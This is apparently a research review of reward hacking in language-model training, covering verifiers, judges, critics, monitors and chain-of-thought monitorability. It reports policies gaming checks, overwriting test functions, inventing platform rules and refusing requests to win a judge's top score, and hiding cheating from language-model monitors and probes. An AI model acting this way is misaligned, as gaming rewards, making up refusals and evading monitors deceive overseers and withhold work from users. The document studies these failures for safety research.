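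Corrupting each response separately did more harm than reversing whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the policy's best score was 86.4% with separate errors (from only two runs), 89.1% with whole groups reversed, and 90.0% with no errors. One likely reason is that when all eight responses in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group gives them the same reward, so their advantages remain zero. With independent errors, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is wrongly accepted, and if only one is, it gets an advantage of 2.47.

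The researchers also replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, both far above the 48.7% before training. Each figure comes from one run. The two verifiers probably differed both in how many errors they made and in which responses they misjudged, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

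An imperfect verifier is therefore good enough when its errors don't depend on how the policy writes, when they vary from one encounter with a problem to the next, and when they are well below half of all verdicts. Even then, the evidence comes mainly from short programming tasks and a limited amount of training. (A single set of runs on science questions gave similar results, with scores of about 60% at error rates of 0%, 5% and 30%.)

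A relevance judge that overrates restatements doesn't meet these conditions. Its overall error rate may start at 2% if restatements are rare, but it rises as training reinforces them and they become more common. The 20% error rate that Plesner and colleagues' policies tolerated therefore doesn't show how much of this bias is safe.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

A verifier can also work as programmed and still check too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that separated the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program checked whether the proposed rule gave every train in the problem the correct label.

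Some models submitted a list of the eastbound trains (train 0, train 1, and so on), which passes the check but would be useless for a new train. Others wrote the list in the form of a rule, such as one that classifies a train as eastbound if it has any of several cars identified by name.

The researchers renamed the trains and cars to expose these answers, leaving colours and other attributes unchanged. Renaming breaks an answer that lists the old names but not one that states a real rule. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed version. The table gives results for the 250 hardest tasks. Its last column is the sum of the other two, which is what the original check would have reported.

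| Model | Passed both checks (%) | Shortcut (%) | Passed the original check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44 | 23.6 | 68 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 73.6 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original check would have ranked GPT-5 nano well above GPT-5. Across all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

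Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with verifiable rewards take shortcuts. None of the models they classed as trained without such rewards took any. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts. The third, which had more reinforcement learning, took 13. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the models also differ in many other ways.

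A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained the same seven-billion-parameter Olmo model twice, changing only the verifier. With the original check, the reward began to diverge from the stricter measure around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed version as the verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The researchers ran each version only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

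Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its combination of colours and lengths, and that list would still pass after the renaming. Testing the rule on new trains would catch this. A similar test would work for the tank problem if the question asked for a formula, since the verifier could try the formula with other tanks and pumps.

Neither check examines the reasoning trace. A policy could reason carefully towards a rule and then submit a list, or guess a correct rule after irrelevant reasoning. The stricter verifier ensures only that the final rule doesn't depend on names.

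### Right answers by unintended routes

The answer to many questions is just a number or a name, which a verifier can't test on new cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how models reach such answers by auditing 3,528 solutions that 11 models wrote to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models read each problem and solution without seeing the reference answer. It flagged solutions in which a guess, a search or a remembered formula replaced the derivation the problem called for.

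The panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers. It flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to expert-level problems. These figures come from tests of finished models, not from training runs.

In one physics example, a model had to find the shape of an elastic rope hanging under its own weight. After getting stuck, it recalled that the shape is a parabola and added a two-line justification. A verifier that checks only the final answer would give the response full credit.

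Another example is harder to condemn. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the number's sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, then tested nearby numbers until it found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a search instead of the number theory they expected. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so finding the six primes proves the answer. The audit therefore counts both unsupported answers and answers reached by an unintended method as hacks, although only the lack of support makes the reasoning unsound.

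The researchers call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that human experts identified, but it also wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. At those rates, misses outnumber false alarms only when more than about 30% of solutions are hacks. The experts' sample had unusually many doubtful cases, so false alarms are probably rarer elsewhere. Even so, the figures for the better models may not be lower bounds.

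The audit also tested a checker that looks for wrong steps, much as some soundness judges do. Only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were hacks. It passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53% of the clean ones, often for small slips. A numerical search can be free of errors and still leave out the derivation, so a judge that checks each step would find nothing to mark down.

Instructions at test time reduced the shortcuts. The strictest prompt asked models to name their method first, label any guessed steps, and decline to answer if they couldn't derive the result. The share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of correct answers that the panel accepted as properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3% of all solutions, so most of the lost accuracy came from shortcuts, at least by the panel's standard. The prompt and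 the panel's instructions came from the same expert labels, so models may partly have learned from the prompt what the panel would accept.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that models take shortcuts because reinforcement learning encourages guessing. When the reward depends only on the answer, a correct guess earns as much as a derivation and more than an admission of failure. They didn't test this by training a model. Newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors, while the rate for Claude Opus rose from 20.4% in version 4.7 to 35.2% in version 4.8. Developers change many things between versions, so these differences neither support nor refute the conjecture.

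### Reasoning that the answer does not use

Even a valid derivation may have played no part in producing the answer, as with Trace C for the tank problem, where the policy had memorised 30. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* introduces a measure of this called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). The method cuts the trace off after k tokens, makes the policy answer immediately, and records the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With T tokens in the whole trace,

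CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart the two probabilities are. It is zero when they are equal.

If the policy has memorised the answer, the probability might be 0.95 from start to finish, which gives a CIR of 0. Suppose instead that the probability is 0.1 for the first 70% of the trace and rises to 0.95 once the policy works out the net gain. The divergence between 0.1 and 0.95 is about 0.43 with natural logarithms, so the CIR is 0.7 × 0.43, or about 0.30. Calculating CIR doesn't require a judge, but a high value doesn't mean the reasoning is valid. Trace A, which wrongly adds the leak to the pump, could score just as well.

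The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), does need a model to read the trace. After a program removes the policy's answer from the trace, GPT-4o-mini tries to answer twice, once from the trace alone and once with the question as well. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The padded trace about the tank contains no numbers, so GPT-4o-mini could reach 30 only with the question, and SR would be 0, even though a relevance judge might give the same trace 0.9.

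The paper applies both measures to Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on answer rewards for 40 tasks, most of them puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, which suggests that the model had practically settled on its answer before writing the trace. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers trained other copies of the model to answer immediately, to test whether the reasoning was needed. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones that reasoned. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned were about 18 points more accurate. A small model can apparently learn to rotate a matrix without written steps, and when it does, rewarding correct answers does not train it to make the steps informative.

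One remedy was to fine-tune the model on a few good traces before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero, 64 traces from the stronger model o3-mini raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. The traces didn't include the answers. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without the traces to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more of them.

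Another remedy was to add CIR or SR to the answer reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. These results are encouraging, but rewarding the measures turns them into proxies that a policy might exploit. At a weight of 1, which worked best, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace gets the same reward as a right answer with an insufficient one.

The easiest way to exploit SR is to copy the question into the trace, since the reader can then solve it from the copy. The researchers anticipated this and evaluated the trained policies with a stricter version that first removes any paraphrase of the question. The gains remained, so copying can't explain all of them. A policy could exploit CIR by learning to give a memorised answer a low probability until it has written a certain amount of text, which would make the text look important. That is a guess about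 what longer training might produce, and there is no sign of it in the results.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which rewards a sampled reasoning trace solely by the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer after that trace. If only one string is correct, the expected reward is the same as for an exact-match check, but the reward varies less because the method doesn't sample an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% after training with a model as the verifier.

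VeriFree has no separate verifier that a policy could fool by outputting a brace, but a trace consisting only of "30" could still earn nearly the full reward. If the policy has memorised the answer, every trace earns about the same reward, so training has little effect on the reasoning. A trace that leads to "half an hour" may also earn less than it should when the reference answer is "30 minutes". But Zhou and colleagues report that a single reference answer was enough for good results even when several forms were correct.

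### What an external check can replace

The four properties that a relevance and soundness score mixes together differ in how much an external check can establish about them.

| Property of the trace | Available check | What still needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is about the question | A rule, if annotators have marked the relevant evidence | Relevance in all other cases |
| Has valid steps | A proof checker for formal steps, or a program for calculations | Informal arguments |
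| Supports the answer | Comparing a reader's answers with and without the question | Whether the support is sound, since the reader is itself a language model |
| Produced the answer | Cutting the trace short and measuring the change in probability | Nothing |

When a task has a checkable answer, a verifier can provide most of what designers want from a relevance score. Relevance is useful there mainly as a sign that the policy is working towards the right answer, and a verifier checks the answer more directly. Designers could drop the relevance score, test the steps' causal importance separately, and use a judge only to check whether the steps support the answer.

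External checks are least able to replace a judge on tasks such as advice and essays. Even cutting the reasoning trace short is less informative on these tasks, because a policy can word the same advice in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording means little.

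## Stronger judges and monitors as a remedy

To reduce reward hacking on tasks such as essays and advice, designers have to improve the judge. Newer judges make fewer mistakes, as Mahmoud and colleagues found for judges that work through a list of criteria. Designers can also use a reasoning judge, a language model that writes an analysis of the response before scoring it.

### Judges that reason before they score

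*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests whether reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores.

Some of these judges learned only to output a score. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the analysis that GPT-OSS-120B wrote before each score. They then went through a round of GRPO with the reward

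1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the trained judge's. An error of three points costs about 0.11. This round mainly reduced malformed replies, from 5–10% of the total to less than 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The policies answered general requests without writing a reasoning trace, so the judges scored whole responses.

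Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked the reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges generally delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

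The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on ordinary responses, multiplied by 100, so 100 would be perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Result of training policies on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, using criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
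| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | High gold scores |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest led to high gold scores. Agreement on ordinary responses therefore predicted training results poorly, as it did for the judges that accepted empty answers. Reasoning wasn't enough by itself, since the third judge also reasoned. The important factor seems to have been imitating the gold judge's analysis at length. Judges that imitated shorter analyses, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, gave worse results.

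### How the policy earned its high scores

The steep rise came from a trick in which the policy refused a request and invented rules to justify the refusal. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. After 1,100 steps with the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a Llama policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note that the response had correctly refused, and an invented set of rules that banned exactly this request. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rules as real, concluded that there was no adversarial content, and gave the response a 9.

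The researchers inspected about 100 of this policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout. They had already instructed the judge, in its prompt, to give very low scores to text crafted to earn high ones. They also tried adding rules against this trick, but that didn't work.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of responses in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The policies trained from Qwen models didn't match its results.

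A second Llama policy was trained with a judge that compared two responses at a time, and each response's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the others in its group. The policy did well on both parts, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It added requirements to the user's request, ones that its own response met but the competing response might not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own.

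A relevance judge could be especially vulnerable to that second trick, because it compares the trace with the question. A trace for the tank problem could begin by misstating the question as "Which quantities affect the filling time?" and then list the capacity, the pump and the leak. If the judge accepts the altered question, the whole list is relevant to it.

### A gold measure with the same weakness

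A gold measure can reveal reward hacking only if the exploit doesn't fool it too. Suppose we ignore noise and split the training judge's bias into a part that it shares with the gold judge and a part of its own:

- **Training judge's score:** r + B(shared) + B(own)
- **Gold judge's score:** r + B(shared)

The gap between the two scores is B(own), the training judge's own bias. If a policy exploits this bias, the gap widens and the researchers notice. But if it exploits the bias the judges share, both scores rise, as they would if the responses had improved.

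Learning to imitate the gold judge's analysis probably increased the shared bias, so the high gold scores in the table can't show that the policies improved. Some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement, but we can't measure how much with a judge that gives a refusal a 9.

The reasoning judges probably blocked the cruder exploits that worked on the other judges, since the policies didn't use them. But the remaining exploits also fooled a much larger model, which made them harder to detect. When a study uses a language model as its gold measure, a growing gap between the training judge's scores and the gold scores is good evidence of hacking, but the lack of a gap is only weak evidence against it.

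### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can also prefer the better response without noticing what is wrong with the other one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, not the team that built CHERRL) measure this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* with *rationale consistency*, the share of human experts' reasons that a judge also gives. Their judges compare two whole responses, list their reasons and then choose a response.

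In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the experts read as 100 characters. They preferred the second response, noting that the first left out the name, used hashtags and went over the limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. The model o3-mini also chose the second response, but it cited the heading "Under 100 Characters" and the emoji, matching none of the experts' four points. The larger o3 checked the lengths and matched three.

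To apply the measure widely, GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate reasons, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven of them. Another model then scored how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human one, from 0 to 1. A reason can count in only one match, so a single broad remark can't cover several points. For N examples,

RC = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / Hₖ

where Sₖ is the highest total match score for example k and Hₖ is its number of human reasons.

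Even the best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The measure explains part of this, because a judge limited to five reasons can't match them all when the experts list seven, and a valid reason that the experts overlooked gets no credit. Comparing models is more informative, because o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

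Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO, using both the verdict and the reasons:

R = C × (1/H) Σ P(k)

C is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The sum covers the positions in the judge's list that match a human reason, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. For a right verdict with four human reasons, matches in positions 1 and 3 give a reward of (1 + 0.67)/4, or 0.42, while matches in positions 4 and 5 give (0.25 + 0.4)/4, or 0.16. The rule encourages the judge to put its best reasons first, but adding weak ones at the end doesn't lower the reward.

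Training the judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that only praised one response, without comparing it to the other, rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised consistency to 37% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, this combined reward raised consistency by only 1.4 points. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

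Judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, a 30-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 82.0% of the time with the combined reward and 75.7% with the verdict reward.

It is less certain that a better judge produces a better policy. A policy trained with the better judge's rewards scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the other judge's. The difference on hard prompts was within the margins of error. The seven-point gain in creative writing is weak evidence of better writing, because a language model assigns the scores and a policy that had learned to refuse requests got 89.6% on the same test.

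The method could help with soundness scores, since a judge may reject a bad trace for the wrong reason. But experts would first have to list the faults in many traces.

### Checking the faults that a judge names

A second model could do part of the experts' work. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a system for mathematical proofs, uses a "meta-verifier" to penalise a judge for making up faults. The judge scores the proof and lists its faults, and the meta-verifier checks whether those faults are real.

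Suppose a trace for the tank problem ignores the leak, divides 240 by 12 and answers 20. A judge rejects it on the grounds that 240 / 12 isn't 20. The verdict is right, so a reward for verdicts alone would reinforce this judgement. A second model that checked the division would find it correct, and the judge could then lose its reward.

Such a check needs no list of human reasons, but it covers less than rationale consistency. It can find invented faults but not faults the judge missed, so a judge could pass by naming only one obvious error. The second model can also be wrong, and if it comes from the same family as the first, it may make the same mistakes.

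### A critic that learns alongside the policy

A fixed judge can fall behind as the policy changes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, respond by training a critic alongside the policy. The critic reads a response and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date or an input on which a program will fail. An external validator then checks that one point. If the response fails, the critic gets 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0. The objective is

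max over policies, min over critics: E[R(s, a, c)]

where R is 1 if response a to request s meets criterion c, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore has to do well on whichever criterion it is most likely to fail. Persuasive writing earns nothing unless it stops the critic from finding a real fault.

Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies and on programming. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% but used almost six times as many checks, and training with a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. In programming, the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training on ordinary tests.

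The programming result is smaller but easier to interpret. For the biographies, FactScore was both the validator in training and the final measure, so a mistake in it could have raised both scores.

The critic has to keep learning. With Qwen3-4B, a frozen critic led to slightly more accurate biographies than a learning one (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but they contained fewer correct facts (17.8 compared with 21.6). The policy had become more accurate mainly by claiming less. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The validator is just as important. When its verdicts were replaced with random ones, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

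None of these critics examined a reasoning trace. To test soundness, a critic could challenge one calculation and let a program check it. But the padded trace for the tank problem makes no false claim, so a critic that looks only for false claims would find nothing, and the trace would earn the full reward. The critic would also need to be able to object that a step is missing. To test relevance, the validator would usually have to be another language model, which brings back the original problem of one model judging another's reasoning.

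### A judge trained on the policy's own responses

Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, also fit the judge to the policy, but do so before the policy's training begins and then keep the judge fixed. In their main experiment, the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each maths or physics problem. GPT-OSS-120B labelled each solution right or wrong, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge learned to reason about each solution and then predict its label. The judge's accuracy on new solutions rose from 70% to 81%.

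This judge read whole worked solutions, so the experiment is more relevant to scored reasoning than most. However, the judge learned to predict whether a solution was correct, not whether each step was sound. The table shows the trained policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions when the judge had no reference answers.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 35.2 |
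| Best of three models that output only a number | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without special training | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's responses | 43.4 |

These figures measure correct answers, so fooling a judge can't raise them. They are good evidence that training with a large reasoning judge can really improve a small policy. Most of the gain came from using a large judge, and the judge's special training added only 1.5 points. On one of the five competitions, the policy did better with the 32-billion-parameter judge that lacked this training.

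The match between judge and policy still seems to matter. Judges trained the same way on other models' solutions became more accurate on those solutions but did not improve the policy further. The judge also had to be more capable than the policy. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own responses left its accuracy at about 57%.

Whitehouse and colleagues' judge was trained only on the starting policy's outputs, so it could still fail on traces that the policy learns to write later. Retraining the judge during the run, as Gao and colleagues suggested for reward models, would be a natural extension. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a pairwise judge on general requests. It matched or beat conventional reward models, but language models scored those results.

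### How a monitor's flag changes the reward

Designers can add a monitor, a separate model that looks for cheating, instead of improving the judge. Wong and colleagues tested monitors on Qwen3-4B in three tasks where it could cheat. In programming, it could overwrite the function that tested its code. In medical chat, it could agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in biographies, it could include many false facts. Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning trace, so the monitors assessed only its final output.

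One type of monitor was a language model that read the response. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The researchers used their flags in three ways:

- **Progressive penalty:** the reward falls in proportion to the monitor's score.
- **Thresholded penalty:** a fixed amount comes off the reward if the score is above a threshold.
- **Screening:** training leaves out the flagged responses.

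The reward in the programming task shows how good a monitor has to be. A program that compiles gets 0.5, and one that passes the tests, honestly or not, gets another 3. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, t the share of cheating responses that the monitor flags, and f the share of honest ones that it flags. With a penalty of 3w for each flag, the average rewards are

- **Cheating:** 3.5 − 3wt
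- **Honest attempt:** 0.5 + 3p − 3wf

Honesty earns more reward than cheating on average only if w(t − f) > 1 − p. Wong and colleagues give the example of a monitor that is 90% accurate, with honest attempts succeeding about 35% of the time. With w = 1, cheating earns 0.8 and honesty about 1.25, and t − f is 0.8, above the required 0.65. If honest attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, the requirement would rise to 0.9 and cheating would earn more under the same monitor. This is another reason why hard problems encourage reward hacking.

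### How policies evaded the monitors

In programming, most runs still ended in hacking when simple penalties were used. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real monitors whose initial accuracy was the same or higher. The policy can learn what a real monitor fails to detect, which lowers t during training.

When the monitor was a language model, the policy learned to make its cheating look innocent. The share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with one, and the share with printed test cases rose from 5% to 21%. In a sample of these runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the monitor used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges from different developers that were not used in training. Evaluating a policy with a second language model therefore gives only limited protection.

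More capable monitors held up better, though all of them had looked equally accurate beforehand. Asking monitors to reason first did not consistently make them more robust, since it improved Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

With a probe as the monitor, the policy first found kinds of cheating that the probe missed, then changed its internal activations so that the probe no longer recognised the rest. Screening still rewarded cheating that the probe missed, but it prevented the change in activations, probably because it never penalises a flagged response and so gives the policy less reason to avoid the flag.

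Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but caused another failure. When a progressive penalty had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong programs that evaded the probe.

### The cost of false alarms

With w = 1, a false alarm on a correct program lowers its reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as for an honest failure. If that was the only correct program in its group, the policy learns nothing from that group. A false alarm on an honest failure can do more harm. Wong and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem. If all 16 fail honestly and the monitor flags one, that response gets an advantage of −3.75, and the policy learns to avoid whatever set off the alarm.

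The researchers still recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more cheating. In the other two tasks, they lowered the threshold and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger language-model monitor or, for probes, screening.

| Task and monitor | Change in hacking rate compared with no monitor (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | −22.4 |
| Medical chat, language model | −23.2 |
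| Biographies, probe | −9 |
| Biographies, language model | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the language model caused no measurable loss. For biographies, the last result required both the lower threshold and the stronger model. The probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the false biographies that emerged in training, compared with 68% of the examples it had learned from. The researchers conclude that, across all their experiments, no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

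These monitors had to detect a specific kind of cheating. With a relevance score, a monitor would have to distinguish padding from a useful restatement of the question, so false alarms would probably be more common. Penalising the trace could also make it a less accurate record of how the policy works.

### What each remedy still relies on

Each remedy reduces the designer's dependence on the original judge by depending on something else.

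| Remedy | What the studies scored | What the designer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge that imitates a stronger one | Whole responses | The stronger judge |
| Rewarding a judge's reasons | Pairs of whole responses | The experts' lists of reasons, and the model that matches them |
| Second check on named faults | Mathematical proofs | The second model |
| Critic trained with the policy | Biographies and programs | The validator, and the critic's ability to find faults |
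| Judge trained on the policy's responses | Worked solutions and general responses | The labels, and the judge's accuracy as the policy changes |
| Monitor | Final responses | The monitor's ability to catch cheating that it hasn't seen before |

The best results came from tasks scored against something other than a language model's opinion, such as a competition answer or a program's tests. Designers who have such a check can use it to test whether a stronger judge helps. Relevance scores for essays or advice have no comparable check, so the only independent one may be people reading a sample of the traces. The researchers discovered the invented platform rules this way, while both the training judge and the gold judge were giving the policy high scores.

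## What scoring does to reasoning as a record of how a model works

Besides the risk that the policy games the judge, rewarding the reasoning trace can make it a less reliable record of what the model is doing. Developers read traces to notice when a model is cheating or deceiving users. If training favours certain kinds of trace, a model can learn to write those kinds regardless of how it actually behaves.

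OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. A trace can be useful in this way without being complete. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that it has little confidence that any frontier model describes its reasoning fully and accurately. But it expects sophisticated step-by-step reasoning to show up in the trace, because a model can do only a limited amount of it without writing anything down. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did no worse, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording.

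### Penalising bad intentions

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early experiment on this problem, using a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model was given partly written programs and had to make all their tests pass. It sometimes subverted the tests instead, and often stated its plan to do so in its trace. GPT-4o, prompted as a monitor, caught far more of the cheating when it read both the traces and the actions than when it saw only the actions.

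OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever a trace triggered the monitor. The policy cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating because the traces no longer mentioned it.

In these runs, the monitor read only the trace and not the changes to the code, so the model could avoid the penalty just by leaving its plan out of the trace. OpenAI chose this set-up to study supervision of the trace in isolation. The result shows that training can make what a model writes diverge from what it does, but not how readily this happens when the monitor sees both the trace and the code changes.

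OpenAI recommended that developers not put strong pressure on the traces of frontier models. It found that light pressure could make models more capable and better aligned, but that developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions. For developers who want to show users a presentable trace, it suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up the original.

### Graders that read traces by accident

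OpenAI later discovered that it had unintentionally scored traces in some of its own training, because some of its judges, which it calls graders, had access to the policy's reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, OpenAI found the problem by building a system that detects this kind of grading and running it on past training runs. The models involved included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

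OpenAI compared graders that could see the traces with graders that couldn't, to find out whether the scores had depended on the traces. The two kinds of grader agreed with each other about as often as two graders without access did when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also found that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the relevant stages of training. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, which also had no effect on the monitorability score, but did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

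In further experiments, OpenAI scored reasoning traces on purpose. Training with these scores, in various amounts, did not change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments applied training pressure to more samples than the accidental scoring had in any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental scoring was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

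Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. Some concern remains partly because the comparison of graders was coarse. If a small change of prompt makes two graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't detect that seeing the trace changes 1% of verdicts. One per cent of 1.5% is 0.015% of the training. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, that would be 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly traces lose their value.

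The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. Suppose the policy mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the trajectories that this grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. The policy might learn to stop mentioning it, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. (The review puts this at 1.5 in 10,000 of all trajectories, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000.) The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. If it did, the trace would probably still reveal a plan for a harmful action, but developers would have lost early evidence that the model had bad aims.

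OpenAI staff told the reviewer that this scenario was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. The reviewer considered the analysis reasonable for readers who give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" for those who suspect it of reporting selectively.

### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic also tries to keep traces out of the reward. It says that it does not train against monitors that read them, with two exceptions. First, it fine-tuned Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models and selected some of those transcripts using filters with access to the traces. Second, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This code sometimes included models that score responses by how much people would prefer them.

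The error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood applies the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gives it only for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, though it thinks some effect is plausible. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long traces, compared with about 0% for previous models. This increase can't be attributed to the error, because Opus 4.6 had the same error and Mythos Preview is more capable.

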